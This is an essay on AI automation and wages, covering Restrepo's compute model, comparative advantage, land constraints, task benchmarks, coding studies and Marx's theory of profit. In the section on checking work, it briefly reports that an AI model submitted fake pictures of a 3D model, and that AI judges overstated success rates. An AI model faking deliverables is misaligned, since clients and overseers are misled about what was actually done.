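Suppose AI can do every task, and a product that sells for $16 takes a worker one hour to plan and one hour to deliver. AI needs 6 units of compute for the planning and 10 for the delivery, so each unit produces $1 of output. A worker who spends an hour on delivery frees 10 units of compute, which can produce another $10 of output elsewhere. An hour of planning would free only 6 units, so she works in delivery, where competing employers pay her $10 an hour.

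Her hour of work is equivalent to 10 extra units of compute. Restrepo converts everyone's work in the same way, using the task in which each person saves the most compute, and adds the total, H, to the compute that computers provide, Q. With constant returns to scale, doubling this combined stock doubles every kind of work and therefore doubles output. Output is then:

Y = A(Q + H)

Here A is the output from one more unit of compute, or $1 in the example. If some supplementary work stays human, the formula has another term for that work. This term cannot exceed the value of the compute that would replace those workers. The table shows what happens to the worker as compute grows.

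| Compute (Q) | Human work in units of compute (H) | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | $20 | $10 | 50% |
| 90 | 10 | $100 | $10 | 10% |
| 990 | 10 | $1,000 | $10 | 1% |

Before full automation, extra computers usually made workers more productive, because people had to do the tasks that computers could not. In Restrepo's formula for full automation, output is the sum of what people and compute contribute, so a thousand extra computers do not change how much a worker adds.

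Trammell argues that cheap machines need not drive her pay down to the cost of a little electricity. If a kilowatt-hour can do a person's job, it produces valuable goods, and the owners of power stations can charge accordingly. Better software need not lower her wage either. If it halved the compute needed for both planning and delivery, she would save only 5 units an hour, but each unit would be worth $2, so an hour of her work would still save $10 of compute.

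The economy is still a long way from the last row of the table. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI compute at about 10^22 operations a second in 2025. By these figures, eight billion brains have between 8,000 and 800,000 times the computing power of the world's AI, which would have to double 13 to 20 times to match them. This comparison is very rough, because doing a person's job may take far more or far less compute than her brain uses.

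*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* also argues that people could keep physical bottleneck work for a long time, because seeing, moving and handling objects come easily to people but take machines enormous amounts of computation. But Restrepo's model already allows the amount of computation to differ between tasks. People would keep this work permanently only if compute stopped growing or no amount of it were enough, and Restrepo assumes neither happens.

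### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists often answer fears about AI with the principle of comparative advantage, which Ricardo developed to explain trade between countries. Two parties can both gain if each concentrates on the work for which it gives up the least, even if one is better at everything. In the example, AI may plan and deliver faster than the worker, but compute is limited, and she saves more of it by delivering than by planning. Some employer will always gain by hiring her for less than $10.

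Comparative advantage therefore keeps the delivery worker's wage above zero but does not make it grow. No employer will pay her more than $10 for a delivery, because compute can do it for that amount. If AI did only the planning and people did all the delivery, plans would pile up while the number of deliveries stayed fixed. Once there is enough compute, AI has to do both planning and delivery, and its cost sets the price of each. Restrepo points out the same result in trade theory, where a country much larger than its trading partner makes both goods and its costs determine their relative price.

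This limit also applies to supplementary work. People who do it earn less than the cost of the compute that would replace them, because otherwise firms would replace them. Musicians, for example, might keep their jobs for centuries without their real wages ever rising.

### Restrepo's proof that total wages are higher

Restrepo proves that, under his assumptions, workers as a group earn at least as much with full automation as they did before AI existed. Suppose a representative 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people used to. With constant returns to scale, they would produce output worth 1% of the old total wages. The rest of the economy would lose output equal to their current wages, because a competitive market pays workers what they add to output. If the zone produced more than the rest of the economy lost, total output would rise. But competitive markets already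 maximize output, so total wages must be at least as high as before.

In the example, a worker without AI splits her time between planning and delivery. She completes half a product an hour and earns $8. With AI she can spend the whole hour on delivery and earns $10.

The proof concerns total wages, so some workers may still lose. It also starts from an economy in which computers do no work. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object in *Discussion* that workers might not gain from a move from today's partial automation to full automation. A change to the example shows that they are right. Suppose AI has learned to plan but not to deliver, and compute is plentiful. Delivery now limits output, so an hour of it is worth the full $16. When AI learns to deliver as well, the wage drops to $10, which is more than the original $8 but much less than the $16 workers had become used to.

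The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's example is consistent with Restrepo's proof that wages will not fall below their level without machines. The wage falls by 85% from its peak, but only to 1, which is that level. People today earn far more than they could without machines, so this guarantee is not very reassuring.

### Scarce land and wages below subsistence

Restrepo's proof also requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. If people in the zone without AI need land and energy, they have to compete with AI for them. Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that this competition could eventually leave workers unable to feed themselves on their wages.

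Barnett uses a standard production function with labour, capital and land. AI systems add to the supply of labour, and investment adds to capital, but land stays fixed. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of s while technology stays the same, the wage is multiplied by s^(−c), where c is land's share of income. If land receives 10% of income, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital cuts the wage by about half.

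Better technology could easily make up for that, and Barnett expects it may do so for many years. But he argues that technical progress must eventually end. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress has nearly stopped, adding more AI systems pushes wages down, as population growth did before the Industrial Revolution.

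In pre-industrial economies, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because people starved and the supply of labour shrank. AI systems need only hardware and energy, so they could keep working for less than it costs to keep a person alive. The same land could grow food or hold computers, and a person might not earn enough to outbid the computers' owners. Comparative advantage does not prevent this, because the $10 hourly wage in the earlier example would not cover a worker's living costs if food and rent came to $12 for each hour worked.

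Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. His long-run argument is strong if progress stops and some essential input stays fixed, but it gives no date. The 20-year estimate is a personal guess rather than a result of the model, and it depends more on whether AI systems multiply faster than the railways, factories and other capital they work with. It also covers only wages, but in *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil expect most people to become much better off while wages collapse, because they will have other income.

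Trammell thinks scarce natural resources are a weak force at present, since their owners receive only a small share of income. Korinek and Suh find that even a small share can matter. In a simulation where a fixed input such as minerals receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even with slow automation and no limit on task complexity. That simulation leaves out technological progress. In another, where AI automates research and there is no fixed input, wages grow explosively. They have no model that combines the two, so they cannot say which effect would be stronger.

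Restrepo answers that AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land. He adds that even if it did not, wages and rents together would still rise, because people own land and other scarce inputs as well as their labour. That is true of the population as a whole, but it does not help wage workers, who own little except their labour power and would pay the higher rents.

### Why theory does not settle what happens to wages

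Trammell defines full automation more strictly than the others. Under his definition, machines must be able to produce everything people consume for less than employers now pay in wages to produce it. He finds that full automation greatly raises output and greatly reduces labour's share of income, but that wages could rise or fall. The table applies three of his production functions to an economy with one worker and a growing stock of capital.

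| | Wage with K = 1 | Wage with K = 100 | Wage with K = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines replace people perfectly: K + L | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Machines replace people imperfectly: (√K + √L)² | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| Machines replace people perfectly, but natural resources are scarce: √(K + L) | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

Labour's share falls to about 1% or less in every row by the time K reaches 10,000. In the second row, machines could produce everything without people, but people still add something that machines do not quite match, and this becomes more valuable as machines are added. A small difference between people and machines can therefore greatly affect wages.

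Wages could fall even if land were not scarce. Trammell gives an example in which firms can use capital either as tools for workers or in factories that need no workers. When the workerless factories become more productive, firms move capital into them until both uses earn the same return, which leaves workers with fewer tools. If workers and owners of the tools each receive half of what the tools help produce, doubling the productivity of the workerless factories halves the wage. Restrepo's proof does not cover this case, because people in a zone without AI would also have to compete for tools.

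Wages rise instead if technology that helps workers improves as fast as technology that replaces them, even though capital could produce everything without people. Investors affect this balance when they choose, for example, between funding a better tool for nurses and a better robot nurse, but nobody knows how they will choose over several decades.

Thompson and colleagues have a related doubt about constant returns to scale, which Restrepo assumes in both his formula and his proof. His production function covers every step from work to people's satisfaction, but what people want changes as they get richer, and they spend more of their income on services such as health care and education. If they come to want things that only people can provide, wages could be higher than Restrepo predicts. If they run out of things to want, extra compute will add less than his formula implies.

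### Transitions limited by compute or by algorithms

Workers would experience the move to full automation very differently depending on whether it is held back by a lack of compute or a lack of know-how. Restrepo compares the two extreme cases. In one, AI researchers know how to automate a task long before there is enough compute to make it worthwhile. In the other, compute is plentiful and firms automate each task as soon as somebody works out how.

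If compute is the limit, change is gradual. In each occupation, AI first takes over the tasks that need the least compute. The occupation's wages dip while people move to its other tasks, then recover. Total wages rise throughout. In the planning and delivery example, the wage rises from $8 to $10 without ever falling.

If algorithms limit what AI can do, wages can rise or fall suddenly. People whose tasks AI cannot yet do may become very well paid, because the rest of production depends on their work. They lose that premium once AI can do the last of their tasks, so a wage might rise from $8 to $16, for example, and then fall to $10. Someone who trained for years expecting to earn $16 would lose the most.

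The two limits can also apply one after the other. Korinek and Suh consider a sudden advance that lets AI do many new tasks before firms have the computers to run it. At first people keep doing those tasks, and the few computers available earn very high returns. Wages fall as firms install more computers, until nobody does the newly automated tasks. After that, additional computers raise the wages of people doing the remaining tasks.

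Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will grow as steadily as Restrepo assumes. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. The chips that run AI have kept improving for longer, though they face the same physical limits. If progress in chips and algorithms slows, more compute will mean proportionally more spending. Thompson and colleagues also cite Maja Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who found that employing people for tasks that computer vision can already do would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

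A shortage of data could slow automation too. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which AI improves at each task by learning from records of the work, so workers help to train their own replacements. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, machines eventually do almost all of them, and wages rise for a time before levelling off. But with a fixed stock of capital, machines take over the last tasks very slowly. If people's share of tasks equalled one divided by the number of years elapsed, for example, it would reach 10% after ten years and 1% only after a hundred.

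A slow transition would give people time to adapt, but it would not change the outcome of Restrepo's model. Wage labour can survive in that outcome as a small part of the economy. People without property would still sell their labour power, and their wage may be higher than today's if AI saves them from tasks in which they add little. But their employers would need them much less. Restrepo observes that if half of today's workers stopped working, the economy would collapse. In the planning and delivery example with 990 units of compute, if everyone stopped working, output would fall by only 1%, while the workers would lose their whole income.

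## Work that may stay with people

AI cannot yet do every cognitive task, but it is much closer than it was a year ago. The best model tested by November 2026 completed about two-fifths of a set of real freelance projects well enough for a client to accept them. People may keep some of the remaining work only until AI improves. They may keep other work even after that, because customers want a person to do it or the law requires one.

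### What AI can complete alone

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 whole paid projects that human professionals had already completed, most of them freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few took more than 100 hours. An AI agent, a system that uses software and carries out many steps on its own, receives the client's brief and files and must hand in finished work. Three people compare the result with the professional's version. The agent passes if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

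In October 2025 the best agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Agents handed in corrupted files, or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the index, Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the newer model scored 41.3% in November, compared with 17.9% for its predecessor and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

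The rise came partly from better models and partly from how the July tests were run. A second agent played a demanding client and sent work back until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the median project originally cost $200. Where AI uses most of that budget, replacing the freelancer saves little, so some of these successes would be so-so automation in Acemoglu and Restrepo's sense.

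The index leaves out work that involves talking to the client or managing a team, so even a score of 100% would not mean that AI could do all remote work. It also contains far more design, video and audio work than most office jobs. The share of office work that AI can do could therefore be higher or lower than a score of 41% suggests.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at tasks that its researchers hand to AI agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing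 the code that runs finished models. Part of the rise may be due to researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, and the figures exclude the tasks they keep for themselves.

### From tasks to jobs

In both tests, somebody has already decided what needs doing. An employee also has to find out what a customer really wants, notice when a request makes no sense, and remember why colleagues rejected the same idea last year. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

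Reliability also matters more over a whole job than in a single task. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks and AI completes each one unaided 46% of the time. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of completing all ten unaided is less than one in two thousand. At 95% per task, the chance would be 60%. OpenAI's agents still need human involvement. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, which covers earlier company figures, reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

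AI can reduce the number of people a firm needs long before it can replace any one of them. Suppose an employee has a project that would take her 11.5 hours without AI. She always lets AI try first, spends an hour checking the result, and does the whole project herself if it fails. If AI succeeds 2.5% of the time, the project takes her 12.2 hours on average, longer than working without it. At a 41.3% success rate, the average falls to about 7.8 hours, so about a third fewer people could do the same number of projects.

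OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40%. The question was hypothetical, and OpenAI sells such agents. Agents are also expensive. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth a day, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use at $23,000.

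### The weak-link argument

A process can go only as fast as the steps that are hardest to speed up. Michael Kremer built a theory of production on a similar idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Charles Jones, with Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Christopher Tonetti, has applied the idea to AI. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises their work as saying that growth is limited by the parts of production and research that are hard to improve, even if AI automates the rest.

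Suppose AI can instantly do the tasks that take up 80% of the working time in a process. Workers still have to do the other 20% for each unit of output, so output per worker can rise at most fivefold. The table shows this limit for different shares of working time, along with the gain if AI makes the automated tasks only ten times faster.

| Share of work automated | Output per worker if those steps take no time | Output per worker if they are ten times faster | Workers needed for the original output, out of 100, if those steps take no time |
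|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 1.8× | 50 |
| 80% | 5× | 3.6× | 20 |
| 95% | 20× | 6.9× | 5 |
| 99% | 100× | 9.2× | 1 |

These gains also require workers to move to the remaining steps. If programmers cannot do the work of the people who approve their code, faster programming only lengthens the queue for approval.

The last column shows that a bottleneck does not guarantee anybody's job. With 80% of the work automated, a firm needs only a fifth of its staff if its sales stay the same, and it must sell five times as much to keep everyone employed. Bottlenecks also do not guarantee high wages across the economy. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages had already collapsed while people still did 9% of tasks. The weak-link argument is a good reason to expect slower growth than AI's performance on single tasks suggests, but a weaker reason to expect secure employment.

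Jones and Tonetti find that growth accelerates very slowly. In their model, fitted to the history of US automation, output in 2060 is only about 19% higher than it would have been without the acceleration. That result depends on tasks being automated at roughly the historical pace. *Bridging Distant Ideas* also describes a model by Davidson and colleagues (2026) in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough.

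In the table, automating the first half of the work doubles the maximum output per worker, and so does going from 98% to 99% automation. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) makes the same point about the final tasks, since automating them removes the last bottlenecks. A long period of modest gains would therefore be consistent either with people keeping the last tasks or with AI being about to take them over.

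### Coding and releases

Software is the best place to test the weak-link argument, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that complete tasks alone.

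| Stage | Output compared with developers without these tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which makes them very poor substitutes. If code and the later human work start with equal weight and the human work stays fixed, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%.

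They also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or customers may need longer to find good ones. If customers lack the attention for more apps, faster programming cannot remove that bottleneck.

However, releases are an imperfect measure of output. A team that publishes an update every month could put three times as many improvements into each one without changing the count. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves. It is strong evidence that counting code exaggerates what AI adds to production, but the 30% may be too low.

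### Whether people keep the bottlenecks

In the same study, autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40% and releases by 10%. Adding the two kinds of agent brought the increase in releases to 30%. The bottleneck has therefore eased somewhat as AI has moved from writing code into later stages.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software firm whose chief technology officer had ordered them to double their output with AI. Ten months later, the average active developer submitted 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. The researchers attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI. They cannot tell how much of the remaining increase came from AI, because it arrived for everyone at once.

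The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The firm responded by automating review. AI reviewed 84% of pull requests, up from about 19%, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. People commented on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, and often approved the others without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up, though this measure would miss problems that take years to appear.

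People reviewed a smaller share of code submissions, 68%, but submissions had more than tripled, so people did over twice as many reviews as before. The figures also imply that about 50% more people were submitting code. This is one growing company with an unlimited budget for AI tools, so its experience may not be typical. Still, AI took over much of the review bottleneck within months, and the firm had more work for people because it produced so much more code.

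Other firms are automating code review too. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey of developers in which only 1% had never used AI for it. Between 39% and 46% used AI to draft comments that a person then checked, and between 13% and 23% let it comment on its own.

Checking work is harder to automate when the result is not code that a computer can run. The Remote Labor Index tried using AI judges, but they overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of its 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the model itself. An AI system that cannot use the software well enough to do the job may also be unable to check it, so progress on one problem should help with the other.

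People at the leading AI companies now spend much of their time deciding what agents should do and checking it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) find in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, so they build tools to monitor the agents instead. Hiring managers increasingly look for judgment and independence rather than technical knowledge. OpenAI's researchers still complain about agents' judgment, but one told the company that they had "no confidence" of keeping their own advantage in ideas. There is no good evidence yet that judgment will remain a human task for longer than code review did.

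### Baumol's cost disease

Some services employ more people because the rest of the economy improves. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol, partly with William Bowen, observed that a string quartet needs as many players and minutes to perform a piece as it did when the composer wrote it. Musicians' pay has risen anyway, because they could leave for industries where productivity and wages have grown. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

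Suppose 110 people work in an economy where an hour of work produces either one manufactured good or one service. Customers want equal numbers of each, so 55 people work in each industry. If factory workers become ten times as productive, ten of them can make 100 goods an hour, and the other 100 people can provide 100 services. A service now costs as much as ten goods, but people can afford more of both. American spending on health care has similarly risen from about 5% of national output in 1960 to about 18% today, although ageing and new treatments also contributed.

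Baumol's mechanism gives good reason to expect more jobs in care and teaching while automation is partial, but it works less well under full automation. Hospitals have had to raise nurses' pay because other employers competed for similar workers. If factories and offices hire nobody, that competition disappears, and nurses' pay depends only on how much customers will spend on human nurses.

The string quartet also shows how technology can get round the problem. A live performance still takes four people, but most listeners today hear a recording, which can reach millions without another hour of work from the musicians.

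### Paying for a human being

A service is safer from automation if customers value having a person provide it. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, made this argument in reply to Trammell and Patel. He expects that even if AI can do every job, people will keep wanting things from one another and will pay for some work because a human does it. The growing sector of human services that Milanovic describes depends on the same preference.

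If Ben Thompson is right, Restrepo's limit on wages does not apply to this work. Restrepo assumes that enough compute can replace anyone, but no amount of compute can provide a conversation with a human being. If people kept spending 30% of their income on such work however productive machines became, most of that 30% could go to workers.

Some people clearly prefer things done or made by people. Computers have been better than the best human chess players since the late 1990s, yet people still follow human championships. *The Handmade Effect* (Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer, 2015) found that buyers paid more for a handmade gift when they wanted it to express love, but not when they wanted the product that worked best.

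Two studies compared how people respond to AI when they know they are dealing with it and when they don't. Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from people or from a chatbot. The chatbot sold as much as skilled staff when customers did not know it was a chatbot, but sales fell by almost 80% when it identified itself at the start. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024) found that messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by humans, until they learned that AI had written them.

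These results support Ben Thompson's view, but they also give companies a reason to hide their use of AI. Neither study shows how much more people would pay for a human. If AI becomes very cheap, a human therapist might cost a hundred times as much as an AI one, and many people who prefer the human would choose the AI. The preference may also weaken as people get used to AI, as many bank customers got used to cash machines. The call experiment took place before ChatGPT existed, and its customers may have expected a chatbot to be bad.

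Chess also shows that a lasting preference for human work doesn't necessarily support many jobs. Millions of people can watch the same few players, so most players earn little or nothing from the game. Care is a more promising source of jobs because one nurse can look after only a few people at a time.

Customers also need income. Suppose owners receive $100 from machines and spend $30 of it on human services. Workers spend 60% of their wages on food, housing and other things that machines produce, and the rest on one another's services. Total wages are then $50, with $30 coming from the owners and $20 from other workers. If owners spend only $3 on human services, total wages fall to $5. People without property cannot support themselves just by serving one another, because the money they pay for food and housing goes to the owners and returns only if the owners buy their services. Their wages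 would depend on the tastes of the rich, like the wages of the 1.2 million servants Marx counted in 1861.

### Work the law reserves for people

Laws can keep people employed regardless of what machines can do or what customers want. New Jersey has banned drivers from filling their own cars since 1949, so its petrol stations still employ attendants, although self-service pumps work well elsewhere. American airlines must have at least two pilots on every flight. In 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, though therapists may still use it for administrative work.

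About a fifth of employed Americans hold a professional licence or certificate. Most licensing rules exist to keep out unqualified people, but many also keep out software, because only a person can hold the licence. These rules often reserve only a decision or a signature for the licence holder, leaving the rest of the work open to automation. If AI drafts a radiologist's reports and she only checks and signs them, the hospital may need far fewer radiologists for the same number of scans.

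Liability gives firms another reason to keep employing people. A company may want an engineer to approve a bridge design because a court can hold her responsible for mistakes. But the law can also make the company itself responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. A firm that can insure itself against such claims does not need an employee to take the blame.

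Governments can also change the rules that require a human to do the work. In January 2026 Utah began a trial that lets an AI system renew some prescriptions without a doctor. As AI becomes cheaper and more reliable, patients will pay a larger premium over AI care wherever a human is required, and licensed workers will have more to lose if the requirement is repealed. A legislature could still keep the jobs, as New Jersey has done for its petrol station attendants. The workers' wages would then depend on political support for the rule as well as on the value of their work.

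## Why Marx's theory ties profit to wage labour

Marx held that profit comes only from the work of wage labourers. In his theory, owners therefore depend on people having jobs as much as workers do, and firms that replace workers with machines gradually remove the source of profit for owners in general.

### From labour to profit

Marx measured the value of a commodity by the labour time normally needed to produce it, including the labour that went into its materials and machines. He wrote in the first volume of *Capital* that a worker "adds fresh value" to the materials, while the value of the materials and machines only reappears in the product. Suppose a machine took 10,000 hours to build and makes 10,000 shirts before it wears out. It passes on one hour to each shirt, or 10,000 hours in all. If it made twice as many shirts, it would pass on half an hour to each.

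Labour power differs from other commodities because its value, the labour time it takes to produce what workers and their families live on, can be less than the time they work. Suppose it takes four hours to produce what a worker and her family need for a day, and she works eight. In the first four hours she adds as much value as her wage, and in the other four she adds surplus value, which her employer keeps. Marx treated profit, interest and rent as shares of this surplus.

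Marx's claim is about value, which he defined in terms of labour, so it is consistent with the fact that a machine can also produce far more goods than went into building it. The economist Ian Steedman later argued that profit does not depend on value in this sense.

Marx called spending on machines and materials constant capital (c), because its value does not change in production. He called spending on wages variable capital (v), because workers turn it into something worth more. The rate of exploitation is surplus value (s) divided by wages, or s/v. Owners want a return on everything they invest, so the rate of profit is s/(c + v).

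| | c | v | s | Rate of exploitation | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 80 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 20% |
| After automation | 98 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 2% |
| After automation, with exploitation five times as intense | 98 | 2 | 10 | 500% | 10% |

Even with exploitation five times as intense, the owners' rate of profit is half what it was before. The last row also favours owners by assuming three times as many hours for the same total wages, since its workers add 12 of new value, compared with 4 in the row above. If hours stay the same, surplus value cannot exceed 4 even if the workers earn nothing, and the rate of profit cannot exceed about 4%. Marx gives a similar example in *Capital Vol. III Part III*. Two workers who needed no wages and worked 12-hour days would provide 24 hours of surplus labour a day, while 24 workers who each did two hours of it would provide 48.

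Marx's law of the falling rate of profit describes a milder case than full automation. In the series that opens his discussion in *Capital, vol. III*, wages stay at 100 while constant capital rises from 50 to 400, and the rate of profit drops from 66⅔% to 20%. He expected total profit to keep growing even as the rate fell. In another of his examples, constant capital rises from 4 million to 15 million and the number of workers from 2 million to 3 million, so total profit grows by half while the rate of profit halves.

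The law therefore assumes that employment keeps growing under capitalism, though more slowly than capital. If AI reduced the number of workers, total profit could fall along with the rate of profit. Marx mentioned this possibility only briefly. He wrote that technology that reduced the absolute number of workers "would cause a revolution", because most of the population would have no place in production.

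### Why firms automate anyway

In Marx's theory, firms automate even though automation lowers profits, because the first firm to automate gains and its competitors then have to follow.

Suppose a typical firm spends 80 on machines and materials and 20 on wages to make 100 shirts. Its workers add 40 of new value, so the shirts are worth 120 and sell for 1.20 each. A rival with better machines spends 90 on machines and materials and 10 on wages to make 120 shirts. By Marx's measure, its shirts are worth only 110 in total, or about 0.92 each, but the market price is still 1.20 because most firms use the old method. The rival can undersell the other firms at 1.10 and still make a profit of 32 on its outlay of 100.

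The other firms now have to buy the same machines. Once they all have, competition pushes the price down to 0.92, and each firm makes 10%, half of what it made before automation. A firm that kept the old machines would do even worse, because its shirts cost 1.00 each to make. The fall in everyone's profits is the disputed step, because the economist Nobuo Okishio proved in 1961 that cost-cutting machines cannot lower the general rate of profit if real wages stay the same.

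Firms may also reject a machine that would save labour. *Capital Vol. III Part III* gives the example of a product that costs 20 shillings to make, including 2 in wages, and contains 2 more shillings of surplus value. A new machine halves the labour but adds 1 shilling of wear. The product's value falls from 22 shillings to 21, which means society needs less labour to make it. But the owner saves 1 shilling in wages and spends 1 shilling more on the machine, so he has no reason to buy it. Firms in Marx's example, like those in Zeira's model, compare the cost of a machine with the wages it saves, so low pay can keep people in jobs that machines could do.

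### Six tendencies that support profit

By the 1860s, Marx thought the harder question was why the rate of profit had not fallen faster, given that industry had added so much machinery in thirty years. The chapter on counteracting influences in *Capital Vol. III Part III* lists six reasons. The last column of the table covers how far each could slow the fall in an economy that employed very few people.

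| Tendency | How it supports the rate of profit | What limits it when few workers are left |
|---|---|---|
| More intense exploitation | Longer hours and faster work yield more surplus value | The remaining workers have only so many hours in a day |
| Wages below the value of labour power | Employers keep part of what workers need to live on | Wages are already a tiny part of costs |
| Cheaper machines and materials | The same equipment ties up less capital | The rate may hold up, but total profit still shrinks |
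| Surplus population | Unemployed people work cheaply in new industries that use few machines | The new industries mechanise in their turn |
| Foreign trade | Imports make necessities and materials cheaper, and investments abroad may earn more | Higher returns abroad last only while other countries use more labour |
| Share capital | Shareholders in railways and similar firms accept low dividends, so these firms do not pull down the average | No new surplus value comes from it |

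Cheaper machines matter most for AI. In the earlier example, automation raised constant capital (c) to 98. But if robots build the robots, the machines contain very little labour, so their value falls too. If c is 8 instead of 98, and v and s are still 2, the rate of profit returns to 20%. Even on Marx's assumptions, then, the rate of profit can be high with few workers. Total profit, measured in labour time, has still fallen from 20 to 2. If no labour remained anywhere, c, v and s would all be zero and the rate of profit would be undefined.

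### The Fragment on Machines

In *The Fragment on Machines*, Marx had earlier sketched a different way for automation to undermine capitalism. The fragment comes from the *Grundrisse*, notebooks he wrote in 1857 and 1858 and never published. They first appeared in Moscow in 1939–41, and in English only in 1973.

The Fragment begins with how automatic machinery changes factory work. A worker with a hand tool supplies the skill, but in an automatic system the skill is built into the machine, and the worker watches over it and prevents interruptions. Society's accumulated knowledge becomes part of the machine, so it belongs to the owner and workers face it as an outside power. As industry develops, wealth comes to depend less on hours worked and more on science and its use in production.

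Marx concluded from this that once direct labour is no longer the main source of wealth, labour time can no longer measure it, and "production based on exchange value breaks down". He called capital a "moving contradiction" because it reduces labour time to a minimum while treating it as the only measure and source of wealth. He thought science and cooperation create the conditions to "blow this foundation sky-high". In the society that follows, people would measure wealth by their free time.

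The rate of profit plays no part in this argument, and Marx did not explain how a measurement problem would stop production. Other passages in the Fragment suggest that capitalism would not collapse. Marx insisted that machines add value only because they contain past labour, or because they let workers spend more of the day on surplus labour. He called direct labour subordinate but still "indispensable", and thought machinery made sense only where masses of workers existed. He also did not expect capitalism to dissolve by itself, since he wrote that the workers must take over their own surplus labour.

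The Fragment's best-known phrase, "general intellect", occurs only once. Marx used it for the general social knowledge that had become a direct force in production. He wrote it in English, and *On the origins of Marx’s general intellect* traces it to the March of Intellect, a British movement for popular education in the 1820s.

### Readings that expect collapse

In *Artificial intelligence and the end of capitalism*, published in The New World, the journalist Paul Mason applies the Fragment to AI. Software, music and designs take work to create, but afterwards any number of people can use them at once and copies cost almost nothing. Mason concludes that such goods should be nearly free, and that only monopolies protected by intellectual property keep their prices up. He wants governments to weaken intellectual property rights, reduce working hours and separate people's income from their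 work.

Mason accepts that Marx abandoned the idea when he wrote *Capital*, but considers it the only coherent account of capitalism's breakdown in Marx's work. He also credits Marx with imagining machines that cost nothing to make, but the Fragment does not describe such machines. Marx thought that capital obtained general scientific progress "free of charge", but that machines were products of labour and had value. Using a large AI model is also unlike copying a song, because somebody has to pay for the computing that each answer takes.

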